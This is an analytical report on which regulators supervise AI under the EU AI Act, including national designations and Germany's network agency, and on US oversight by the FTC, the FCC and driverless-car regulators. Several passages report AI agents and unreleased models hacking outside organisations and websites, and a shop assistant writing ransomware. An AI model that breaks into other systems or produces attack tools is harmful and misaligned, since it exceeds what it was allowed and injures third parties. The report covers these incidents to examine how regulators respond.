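The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the shift by the need for coherence and the reach of these systems. The Commission already supervised general-purpose models under the AI Act and very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, so one body could now examine the chatbot, the model inside it and the platform around it. This advantage is limited because, according to the same preamble, officials may use information from an investigation under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

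Europe's data protection authorities accepted the case for centralising supervision but worried about giving the AI Office exclusive power. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted in January while the law was still a proposal, warned that national authorities might be unable to start a case "if the AI Office has not already acted or does not want to". It also asked for a clearer definition of the models that trigger exclusive power. Lawmakers responded to the warning by adding a procedure for asking the office to act.

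The two bodies had less success with the EDPS's own role. They wanted Article 75 itself to exclude systems that EU institutions use, but lawmakers left that exclusion in the preamble. Article 74 names the EDPS as supervisor, which makes the intention clear enough, but a company could still argue that the two binding articles conflict.

The authorities feared that having to go through a market surveillance authority under Article 77 would slow them down. They asked lawmakers to limit the market surveillance authority to passing on requests, with no say over whether they were necessary. The final law requires it to respond "without undue delay" and protects the independence of the bodies making requests, but does not bar it from judging whether a request is necessary.

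The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. Duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission pointed to late national designations and missing technical standards. It had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than these dates. The EDPB and EDPS objected that a movable deadline could undermine legal certainty, and that any delay left people's rights less protected. Lawmakers kept the delay but replaced the movable deadline with fixed dates.

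The delay lasts longer for older systems. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, the duties apply to that system only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, the company can keep selling new copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### One hiring tool, several authorities

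Suppose that in early 2028 a software firm launches a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool runs on a large AI developer's model, and a supermarket chain uses it to hire cashiers. Hiring is an Annex III use, so the tool is high-risk. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can need an outside certifier, so the firm checks its own compliance and the notifying authority has no role.

A rejected applicant complains that the tool marks down people with foreign names. The software firm and the developer are separate companies, so the case belongs to the national market surveillance authority.

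| Authority | What it can demand | Where it must hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | The firm's documentation and data, source code as a last resort, and correction or withdrawal of the tool | To the AI Office, for action against the model's developer |
| Equality body | AI Act documents, through the market surveillance authority | To the market surveillance authority, for a correction under the AI Act |
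| Data protection authority | Under the GDPR, information from the firm and the supermarket about how they use applicants' data | To the lead authority in another country, if a company has its main establishment there |
| AI Office | The developer's documents, access to the model, and changes to it | To the market surveillance authority, for action against the firm or the supermarket |

The firm's files may not explain the rankings, because the bias could come from the model's training. The act requires the firm and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs, and the Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. If the market surveillance authority still can't get what it needs after "all appropriate efforts", it can ask the AI Office. The office must respond within 30 days, but it provides the information it "considers to be relevant",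 so it decides how much the national authority sees.

Small changes to the example could change which authority is responsible. If the developer had built the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and the national authority would supervise only the supermarket. The same would happen if the tool were part of a professional networking site large enough for designation. If a bank used the tool to hire cashiers, its financial supervisor would probably not take over, because hiring staff is not directly connected with providing financial services. If an EU agency used the tool, the EDPS would supervise the agency.

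### When the danger comes from the model

Suppose the tool breaks into a university's records to check applicants' degrees. The national authority can order the firm to remove the degree-checking feature or withdraw the tool, but it cannot order the developer to change the model. The AI Office can order the developer to act but has no power over this tool or its users, so a complete response needs both authorities.

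The act provides ways to refer a problem to another regulator, but they are weaker for models than for systems. Under Article 88, a national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but the article sets no deadline for a reply. The 30-day rule on information covers only investigations of high-risk systems. The electronics shop's assistant, which wrote ransomware for a user, would not normally count as high-risk, so an authority investigating it could not rely on the rule. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its developer, and the office has a channel for whistleblowers.

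The act's rules on models apply to providers who place a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A model that a developer is still testing in-house may not count as placed on the market. This question arose when the EU began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

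### If the AI Office does not act

A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system under the AI Office's exclusive power can send the office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules at issue. The office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not.

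If the AI Office declines, Article 75 gives the national authority no power to take the case itself and no specific right of appeal. A government could try to sue the Commission under the general rules of the EU treaties, but EU courts usually leave the Commission wide discretion over which cases to pursue.

The GDPR gives national regulators more room to intervene. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, can still take urgent measures against ChatGPT even though Ireland's authority leads, and the AI Act preserves that power. But if an Italian market surveillance authority thought ChatGPT was dangerous for some other reason covered by the AI Act, it might wait four months just to learn whether the European Commission planned to act.

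Giving the AI Office exclusive power removes the backup that Landau valued. The amount of protection lost depends on whether national authorities could have judged these systems. A country with no AI specialists loses little, but one with a capable testing team would have to persuade the AI Office to act on its findings.

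## Which regulators did EU countries choose, and why?

EU governments have been slow to choose their supervisors under the AI Act. By the summer of 2026, telecom and communications regulators held, or were expected to hold, the main role in ten of the 27 EU countries. Data protection authorities had brought the first European cases against chatbots and had asked for the role, but only Luxembourg's government proposed to put one in sole charge.

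### Counting the authorities

A week before the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities, 13 countries had announced none and 21 had not yet submitted a law to implement the act, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025). Pinto had searched official websites, the press and legal blogs since February.

Pinto compared the plans of the other 14 countries. The plans tended to concentrate the notifying role in few bodies, split market surveillance among several, and rely more on existing institutions than new ones. Some gave data protection authorities a share of market surveillance, while others left them out. The sample is weaker because Bulgaria's plan came from a minor party in parliament and Germany's was an unofficial draft from before the 2025 election. Pinto also had to use machine translation for many documents.

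Marcelin reported that the Commission's list of single points of contact had entries for only eight countries in March 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed eight in April, and marked the entries for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting final adoption. The list lags behind national law. Slovenia's law had been in force since November 2025, and Denmark, Finland and Hungary had no entry although they had already named their authorities.

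As of 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the act. Twelve had named one of the two or had only a bill or an announcement, and six had named neither. Germany has since passed its law, bringing the total to at least ten.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) describes a database from Ireland's ADAPT research centre that lists 72 bodies with a role under the act in the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Cabas Arráiz classifies 67% of these 30 countries as having a distributed model, about 27% as centralised and about 7% as undefined.

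Most countries have clearly split the work, but the exact shares depend heavily on how one classifies the mixed cases. Cabas Arráiz counts the Netherlands as centralised under its data protection authority, although a Dutch draft law of April 2026 would divide the work among ten authorities. Germany also counts as centralised, although other bodies there supervise AI in finance and medical devices. The eight countries Cabas Arráiz names as centralised account for the whole 27%, so Cyprus must fall outside that group, even though a single commissioner there holds every role.

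The law firm CMS arrived at a far larger number in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. It started from the Commission's lists of every body that checks products under EU law, which cover 38 product categories. Its examples include Greece's recycling agency, a workplace safety office in northern Finland and the economic inspectorate of Madeira. CMS reasons that the body that already checks a product must also check any AI in it. Adding 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights brings its total to more than 2,200.

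CMS is right about the principle, but its figure is too high because its categories include tobacco, crystal glass and textile labels, none of which the AI Act classes as high-risk. Pinto counted product inspectorates only if a national AI law named them. A toy inspectorate that no AI law mentions would therefore appear in CMS's count but not in Pinto's.

| Count | Date | What it includes | Result |
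|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto | July 2025 | Countries with a published plan | 14 of 27 |
| Marcelin | March 2026 | Countries on the Commission's list of contact points | 8 of 27 |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | Countries that had named both required authorities | 9 of 27 |
| Cabas Arráiz | September 2026 | Bodies with a role under the act, in 30 countries | 72 |
| CMS | Undated | All bodies that check products under EU law | About 2,000 |

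### Why the delays matter

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes the delays to disputes over powers, slow parliaments and national politics. French officials reportedly spent months dividing the work between agencies. Luxembourg's government introduced its bill in December 2024, but parliament was still examining it when the deadline passed. Germany had just held an early election. According to Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025), Austria had an AI help desk at its telecom regulator in May 2025 but no designated supervisor. This was still the case in June 2026.

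Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline and made the Agency for Digital Government the coordinator, with the data protection authority and the court administration as further supervisors. But when the act's transparency rules, including the duty to label deepfakes, began to apply a year later, Denmark had not decided who would supervise them. According to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a bill on supervision had lapsed because of the March 2026 election. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, pointed out that anyone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. An industry association objected that companies could not postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year.

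A table of designations can therefore list a country as finished even though nobody there enforces part of the act. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills and concluded that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do.

### Who leads in each country

The table groups countries by their main authority, which is usually the single point of contact. It uses the Future of Life Institute's information from June 2026, updated to reflect Germany's law.

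| Type of main authority | In law or formally designated | Proposed, announced or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom or communications | Cyprus, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Slovenia | Belgium, Czech Republic, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| Data protection | None | Luxembourg; the Netherlands, jointly with the digital infrastructure inspectorate |
| Consumer protection | None | France, Latvia |
| Cybersecurity | Italy | None |
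| New AI agency | Spain, with a bill pending on the division of powers | Poland |
| Digital agency | Denmark, Malta | Slovakia |
| Government minister | Hungary, Ireland | None |

Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had not settled on a main authority by then. Poland was close to creating its Commission on Development and Safety of AI after the lower house of parliament passed the bill on 11 June.

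The data protection authority often has a smaller role when another body leads. It supervises some AI systems in Denmark and Malta, and would do so in Slovakia under a draft law. The lead authority also rarely works alone. Finland's transport and communications agency, for example, coordinates a group that includes the energy and medicines regulators.

### Germany: the network agency or the data protection authorities?

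Germany's dispute is the best documented. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024), a German foundation, examined existing agencies that could oversee AI, because building a new one might slow the crucial first phase. It considered the cartel office, the cybersecurity office, the federal data protection commissioner and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecoms, energy networks, post and railways. It found that the cartel and cybersecurity offices lacked the independence the AI Act requires.

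The hardest question was who should supervise AI in policing, border control, courts and elections, where any alternative to a data protection authority must meet the same legal conditions. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board had recommended that governments choose data protection authorities for this. The German government wanted to use the network agency here too, and gave its reasons in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill it sent to parliament in March 2026. It had three objections to the data protection commissioner:

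- Dividing the work between authorities would cause boundary problems and leave companies unsure whom to approach.
- Data protection authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights and have no experience in product regulation, so they might interpret the act differently from the network agency.
- AI specialists are scarce, and the authorities would compete for them.

The boundary argument is weak because the government's own bill divided the work among many bodies. The shortage of specialists is a better reason to concentrate the work. The point about interpretation is the most revealing. The government stressed that the act aims to promote innovation through uniform market rules and legal certainty, as well as to protect rights, and it wanted a supervisor that would give weight to both aims.

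The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's 16 states, responded with legal objections, which the government forwarded to parliament in April (Bundesregierung, 2026). An EU directive on data protection in criminal matters sets conditions for the independence of supervisors and the appointment of their members. The Bundesrat warned that a body made up of network agency officials might not meet these conditions, and that the Commission could then take Germany to court. It asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities. Sombetzki (2025), in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, had also demanded independent and competent supervision of the state's own sensitive uses of AI, and a compulsory public register of the systems that federal authorities use.

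The government largely won. The Bundestag passed the bill in June, as ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported. In July the Bundesrat let it through after an attempt to send it to a mediation committee failed, according to Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026). Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports that it came into force on 29 July.

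The final text, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the network agency the supervisor wherever the law names no other authority. It sets up an "AI market surveillance chamber" inside the agency for the sensitive state uses. The chamber consists of the agency's president, who chairs it, and the vice-presidents. The members may neither seek nor accept instructions, and agency staff who work for the chamber answer only to them. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year.

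These safeguards do not fully answer the Bundesrat's concern, because the same officials also run an agency that does part of its work under the digital ministry's supervision. The president takes instructions from the ministry in that work but must ignore it when the chamber examines a federal police system. A court may have to decide whether this arrangement is independent enough.

The chamber also has less to supervise than one might expect from the argument over it, because state law decides who supervises state bodies' use of AI, and the states run most of Germany's police. A state could still choose its own data protection authority to supervise its police.

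Other exceptions divide the work further:

| Where the AI is | Supervisor in Germany |
|---|---|
| Medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | The body that already checks the product |
| Regulated financial services | Usually BaFin, the financial supervisor |
| Journalism and advertising by media companies | Authorities chosen by the states |
| Public bodies of the states | Authorities chosen by the states |
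| Federal tax administration | The network agency, with the finance ministry's consent |
| Most other uses, such as private hiring | The network agency |

The tax exception is hard to reconcile with independent supervision. If the network agency suspects that a federal tax office is breaking the act, it can enforce the rules only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two do not agree by a deadline set by the agency, the ministry takes over supervision of the case.

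In Germany, two regulators can oversee AI at the same bank. BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises a bank's tool for judging borrowers, while the Federal Network Agency supervises its tool for ranking job applicants. The Bundesrat wanted BaFin to supervise both, but the law left the hiring tool with the network agency.

### Who wanted less work, and what the work costs

The German states also tried to pass some AI oversight to the federal government. The Bundesrat asked the federal government to take over AI checks on regulated products, many of which state inspectors carry out. It also wanted to let states transfer supervision of their own public bodies to federal authorities by treaty. It warned that as many as 16 authorities might separately assess one tax program that every state used.

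The final law left product checks with the existing inspectors and made neither of the other changes. Instead, a Bundestag committee added a joint federal and state committee on AI to coordinate the supervisors. The law also sets up a competence centre at the network agency to help other authorities with complex decisions when they ask.

The states had a clear financial motive. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), an independent council that reviews the cost of German laws, estimated that administering the law would cost the federal government about €15.9 million a year and the states about €33.1 million. The states therefore bear about two thirds of the cost, even though the law's main purpose was to concentrate expertise.

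The bill lists the posts and money that each federal agency would need. The costs below cover staff, materials and overheads.

| Agency | New posts | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | 43 | €6.2 million, plus €6.3 million, mainly for IT and a test environment |
| Cybersecurity office | 13 | €2.5 million |
| IT office for the security services | 8 | €1.5 million |
| Workplace safety institute | 5 | €1.0 million |
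| Data protection commissioner | Not stated | €1.0 million |

About ten of the network agency's 43 posts are for general administration. That leaves about 33 for work such as handling complaints, running the test environment where companies can try out systems, and staying in contact with Brussels. This is a modest team for an economy of Germany's size. The government planned a later review that could lead to more posts.

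### Italy: the regulator that acted first

In March 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which had taken ChatGPT offline in Italy a year earlier, wrote to parliament and the government to argue that its independence and experience made it the right AI authority. The government chose two other bodies. Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October that year, makes the National Cybersecurity Agency the main market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. CMS notes that the central bank, the stock market regulator and the insurance regulator also supervise AI in their sectors.

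The choice matters because Parliament elects the Garante's four board members, while the prime minister appoints the head of the cybersecurity agency and directs cybersecurity policy.

No direct evidence shows that this choice was punishment for the Garante's ChatGPT order, though the timing allows it, and the government had other reasons to want a cybersecurity agency involved. The Garante's defeat in court over its OpenAI fine can't explain the choice, because the judgment came in March 2026, months after the law.

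The rule that troubled the German states also applies in Italy. To supervise police and border systems, the cybersecurity agency, which is under the prime minister's direction, would have to meet the same independence conditions as a data protection authority, regardless of its expertise in cyberattacks.

### Ireland, Spain, Luxembourg and Slovenia

Ireland divided AI oversight among more regulators than most EU countries did. Euronews (2025) reported that in September 2025 the government named some 15 existing authorities and said Ireland was among the few countries that were fully ready. The minister for enterprise became the single point of contact. A National AI Office, planned for August 2026, would take over that role and coordinate the authorities.

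Spain set up a new AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. The agency is part of the digital ministry but has some autonomy. Under a draft law that CMS describes, it would enforce most of the act's bans, the transparency rules, and the rules for biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and essential services. Other authorities would supervise the remaining areas.

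Luxembourg is the exception among the smaller countries. Its bill would make the National Commission for Data Protection both the main market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. Three other bodies would share the notifying role. An AI developer in Luxembourg would then often face one regulator under both the GDPR and the AI Act, which would remove some jurisdictional disputes but leave fewer independent checks.

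Slovenia gave its communications regulator the central role and other authorities a share of market surveillance. It also named five notifying authorities, each for a different type of system. That is an unusually fine division for a country of about two million people, and each body will probably have few AI cases to learn from.

### Which explanations fit?

Regulators' familiarity with product checks explains more of the choices than any other factor, though for most countries this is only a correlation. The AI Act borrows its methods from product safety law. Germany's network agency already checks radio equipment on the market, as do some other telecom regulators, and the consumer authorities that France and Latvia prefer check ordinary products. Familiarity with product checks does not explain why Italy chose its cybersecurity agency or why Hungary chose its minister for enterprise development.

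Few countries built a new agency, partly because they wanted to use existing staff. Germany's government rejected a single authority for all AI mainly because it would take too long to create. But saving time and money was not a reason to choose a telecom regulator over a data protection authority, since data protection authorities also had staff, offices and years of experience with digital companies.

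Governments treated independence from ministers more as a legal constraint than as a goal. A lack of independence counted against two German candidates, but Hungary made a minister its market surveillance authority and Ireland made one its contact point. Spain's agency is attached to a ministry, and Italy's main supervisor is close to the prime minister. A wish to keep control would explain these choices better than a wish for independence, though it doesn't explain Luxembourg's choice well.

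Fear of strict enforcement probably played some part in Germany. The government worried that the data protection authorities would put rights ahead of the act's other aims, though it did not call them too strict. Industry was pleased with the result. The KI Bundesverband (2026), which represents German AI companies, thought a specialised chamber at the network agency would make enforcement more uniform and give companies legal certainty. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, whose members could earn fees for certifying AI, also welcomed the concentration of supervision and called for a quick start. But industry's approval does not prove that it shaped the law, and the government stated that no outside submission had substantially determined the bill.

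Lobbying by the agencies seems to have achieved little. The data protection authorities campaigned openly in Brussels and Rome, and mostly received supporting roles. Their campaign still fits Wilson's account of turf, because supervising AI in policing resembles work they already do. The German states asked somebody else to take on the supervision, as the theory predicts for costly, technical work that earns little public credit. This evidence is limited because the Bundesrat represents the state governments, which pay the inspectors, and the inspectors themselves might have welcomed the new powers.

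### What the choices mean for capability risk

Examining the most capable models is the AI Office's task, so none of these governments was choosing who would do it. Germany's law, for example, applies expressly to AI systems. A country's choice between a telecom regulator and a data protection authority therefore makes little difference to who tests a model for its ability to write ransomware. The designations also don't show whether any national regulator would have wanted that job, because governments could not assign it to one.

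The choice of regulator affects who might notice a dangerous model in use. Italy's cybersecurity agency is probably better placed than most regulators to recognise that a company's AI assistant can carry out an attack. It could act against the assistant if the AI Act's rules for systems covered the problem, but it would have to refer the underlying model to Brussels. Germany's cybersecurity office also knows the subject, but its formal role under the new law is much narrower. It approves the organisations that certify biometric systems until Germany names another authority to take over.

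National authorities with less expertise can call on the EU's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. This gives small countries access to knowledge they could not afford on their own. As Pinto explains, the panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office still decides what to do about the model.

Regulators' staff numbers do not match the risks they oversee. The German network agency plans 43 posts, more than the 36 people Stan reported in the AI Office unit that evaluates models for the whole EU. The comparison is rough, because the German posts cover a wider range of work and the AI Office has other units. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

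Late designations can also prevent a country from asking the EU's AI Office to act on a system such as ChatGPT. The request has to go through the country's single point of contact, and Greece did not have one in June 2026.

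## Which US regulators claim AI products and services?

Congress has passed no general AI law, so the United States has no equivalent of the EU's designations. Federal agencies claim authority over AI by applying existing statutes. States have their own regulators, and in December 2025 President Trump asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), both federal agencies, to consider overriding state AI laws.

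### How the FTC builds a case

The FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive practices covers an AI developer in the same way as a furniture shop. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, treats it as settled that AI products have no exemption. A case usually goes like this:

1. Staff investigate. They can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, for documents, written answers or testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.
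2. Staff choose a charge, either deception (a misleading claim or omission) or unfairness (substantial injury to consumers).
3. The commissioners vote on whether to bring the case.
4. Most companies settle and accept an order. One that fights may face a trial inside the agency, with an appeal to a federal court, or an FTC lawsuit.
5. The order typically lasts 20 years, and breaking it can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

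A first offence under this ban usually brings no fine, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, the FTC can't use its main injunction power to get customers' money back. Its orders can still be severe. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

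Most of the FTC's AI cases have been about advertising. Sayyed lists four recent cases. DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer", IntelliVision claimed that its face recognition was free of racial and gender bias, Evolv overstated what its weapons scanners could detect, and Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing put it at 53%. To win such a case, the FTC has to learn how well the product works, but only to compare that with what the company promised, so a developer that promises less is safer from this charge even if its product is no better.

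### Companion chatbots

The FTC has also used its power to demand reports from companies it does not suspect of an offence. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to report on chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they approve characters, how they enforce age limits, how they make money from users' attention, and what they do with users' conversations.

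In its study, the FTC asked companies about testing before release, which is about as close as it comes to preventive supervision. But the study followed lawsuits by parents whose teenage children had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. The study also gives the FTC only information, and to change anything, the agency would have to open a case or persuade the companies.

### The safety-incident subpoenas

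The FTC began a broader investigation in the summer of 2026. An FTC official confirmed it on 30 September, when Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it also covered METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

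OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). That warning is weak evidence of what the FTC can order, because companies about to sell shares have good reason to list every risk they can think of.

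The incidents fit the statute awkwardly. In several of them an unreleased model had hacked websites, and an unreleased model has no customers to mislead. The FTC has not said what it might charge, but its past cases suggest three routes:

| What the documents might show | Possible charge | What an order could require |
|---|---|---|
| The company advertised safeguards that it lacked or knew to be weak | Deception | Truthful claims, with tests to support them |
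| Poor containment let a model break into other people's systems | Unfairness, if consumers suffered substantial injury | Specific safety measures and outside audits |
| The company used customers' data in ways its privacy policy ruled out | Deception | Deletion of the data and of models trained on it |

The middle route is the one relevant to capability risk. The FTC has used it for years against companies with weak data security, but in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory. The order required LabMD to run a "reasonable" security programme, which the court found too vague to enforce. An order to make a model reasonably safe could fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to specify measures, such as isolating models from the internet during tests, and specialists are still working out which measures are enough for the most capable models.

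Even a well-drafted order would come late, because a developer does not need a licence from the FTC or have to notify it of a new model. The agency can act before anyone gets hurt, since the unfairness test covers conduct that is "likely to cause" injury. But it must then prove that injury is likely, mostly with evidence that the company holds, which is much harder than proving an attack that has already happened.

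State attorneys general also compete with the FTC for the easier part of the job. On the day the FTC sent the subpoenas, a group of them sued OpenAI under state consumer laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was. The reputation theory predicts that several regulators will pursue a false claim with young victims. The федераl investigation fits the theory less well. Capelouto and Gold report that the FTC had opened it before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so embarrassment over that episode can't have been the original motive, though it may explain why the investigation moved quickly afterwards.

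### The FTC's argument against state laws

Trump's order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. It also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC missed its 11 March 2026 deadline, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) noted, and published a proposal on 1 July after a 2–0 vote.

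Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to answer accurately, so a company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal, such as an ideological one, deceives them. A state law that forces a company to do this conflicts with the federal ban on deception and is preempted. The FTC's main example is Colorado. It argues that a developer who might be liable for a customer's discriminatory use of a model, in hiring for instance, could alter the model's answers to reduce that risk.

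The FTC's own remedy weakens its claim of a conflict with state law. A company can avoid deception by telling users prominently and repeatedly what its system aims for, so a developer in Colorado could obey the state and tell its users that it does. Arnold & Porter raise this objection but note that the FTC might reply that state pressure could change a model in ways that are hard to disclose fully. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the proposal exceeds the FTC's powers and would violate the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of acceptable speech.

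The policy statement was still a proposal at the end of November 2026, and even a final version would not bind the courts. The broader campaign may have had more effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

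The law firm Steptoe observes in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* that the proposal moves deception law from claims about a product to the design of the model. An FTC investigator applying it would have to ask what a developer trained the model to aim for, but the questions would be about bias and accuracy. Another law firm, Spencer Fane (2026), reads the proposal to mean that ordinary mistakes caused by technical limits are not violations by themselves, and that blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks raises no issue. The proposal would therefore let a developer train its model to refuse to write ransomware but would not require it.

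### Does telecom law cover AI?

The FCC's firmest claim is over phone calls. A 1991 statute restricts calls that use an "artificial" voice, and in February 2024 the FCC ruled that this includes voices made with AI. The previous month, New Hampshire voters had received calls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million. In October 2026 it was considering a request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The FCC has no say over voice-imitation software until someone uses it for a call.

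The FCC's claim against state AI laws is much more ambitious. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the FCC override state rules that prohibit a telecom service, outright or in effect. In September 2025, before Trump's order, the FCC opened an inquiry that asked, among other things, whether state limits on AI had this effect on wireline networks. The law firm HWG's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025) suggested that companies might comment on how such limits affect permits, customer service and network design.

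Trump's order directed the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. FCC chairman Brendan Carr promised to do so and told FedScoop, "We're open-minded on where that goes." The order gives the FCC 90 days to open the proceeding once the Commerce Department has identified the state laws at issue, but Axios reported in April that Commerce had missed its deadline for identifying them. In late November, Broadband Breakfast listed the year's main attempts to override state laws as an executive order, a framework for legislation and the FTC's proposal. The list included nothing from the FCC.

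Twenty-three state attorneys general told the FCC that its inquiry went far beyond its authority. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* (2025) summarises the laws they were defending, which cover matters such as scams, rents set by AI, and the right to opt out of automated decisions. They argued that none of these laws was "remotely related" to limiting telecom networks. EPIC (2026) and two other groups added that Congress had never given the FCC this jurisdiction. More generally, the Congressional Research Service has concluded that the FCC can override state law only for services it has jurisdiction to regulate, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025).

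Two court rulings on broadband weaken the FCC's claim to authority over AI. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not bar states from regulating broadband after giving up most of its own authority over it. In January 2025 another held that broadband is an "information service", a category over which the FCC has little power. If the Communications Act covers chatbots at all, they are presumably information services too, so the FCC would have little authority over them and little basis for displacing state rules.

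The FCC has a plausible case in a narrow area. If a state required a human to approve every decision by software that reroutes phone traffic, an operator could reasonably argue that the rule stopped it from running a modern network, and section 253 might apply. Requiring AI developers to publish safety reports has no such effect on anyone's phone service. Congress could give the FCC authority over AI models, but a president can't do it by executive order.

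### Driverless cars under two levels of supervision

American regulators supervise AI more closely in driverless cars than in almost any other product. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether and where an operator's cars may drive with nobody at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, regulates vehicle design nationwide. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the agency doesn't approve cars before sale, but it collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls, which for driverless cars often mean software updates.

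The federal agency has mostly caught faults that recur across a fleet. It began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, in 2024. A year later Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars after at least 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it recalled over 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Officials in Austin, Texas, had recorded this on cameras fitted to the buses, and they reported further cases after Waymo updated its software. Without this evidence from outside the company, the first fix might have seemed to work.

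The state can act faster than federal regulators. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. About three weeks later, the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which took the cars off the road, and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. The federal recall to correct the software followed in November.

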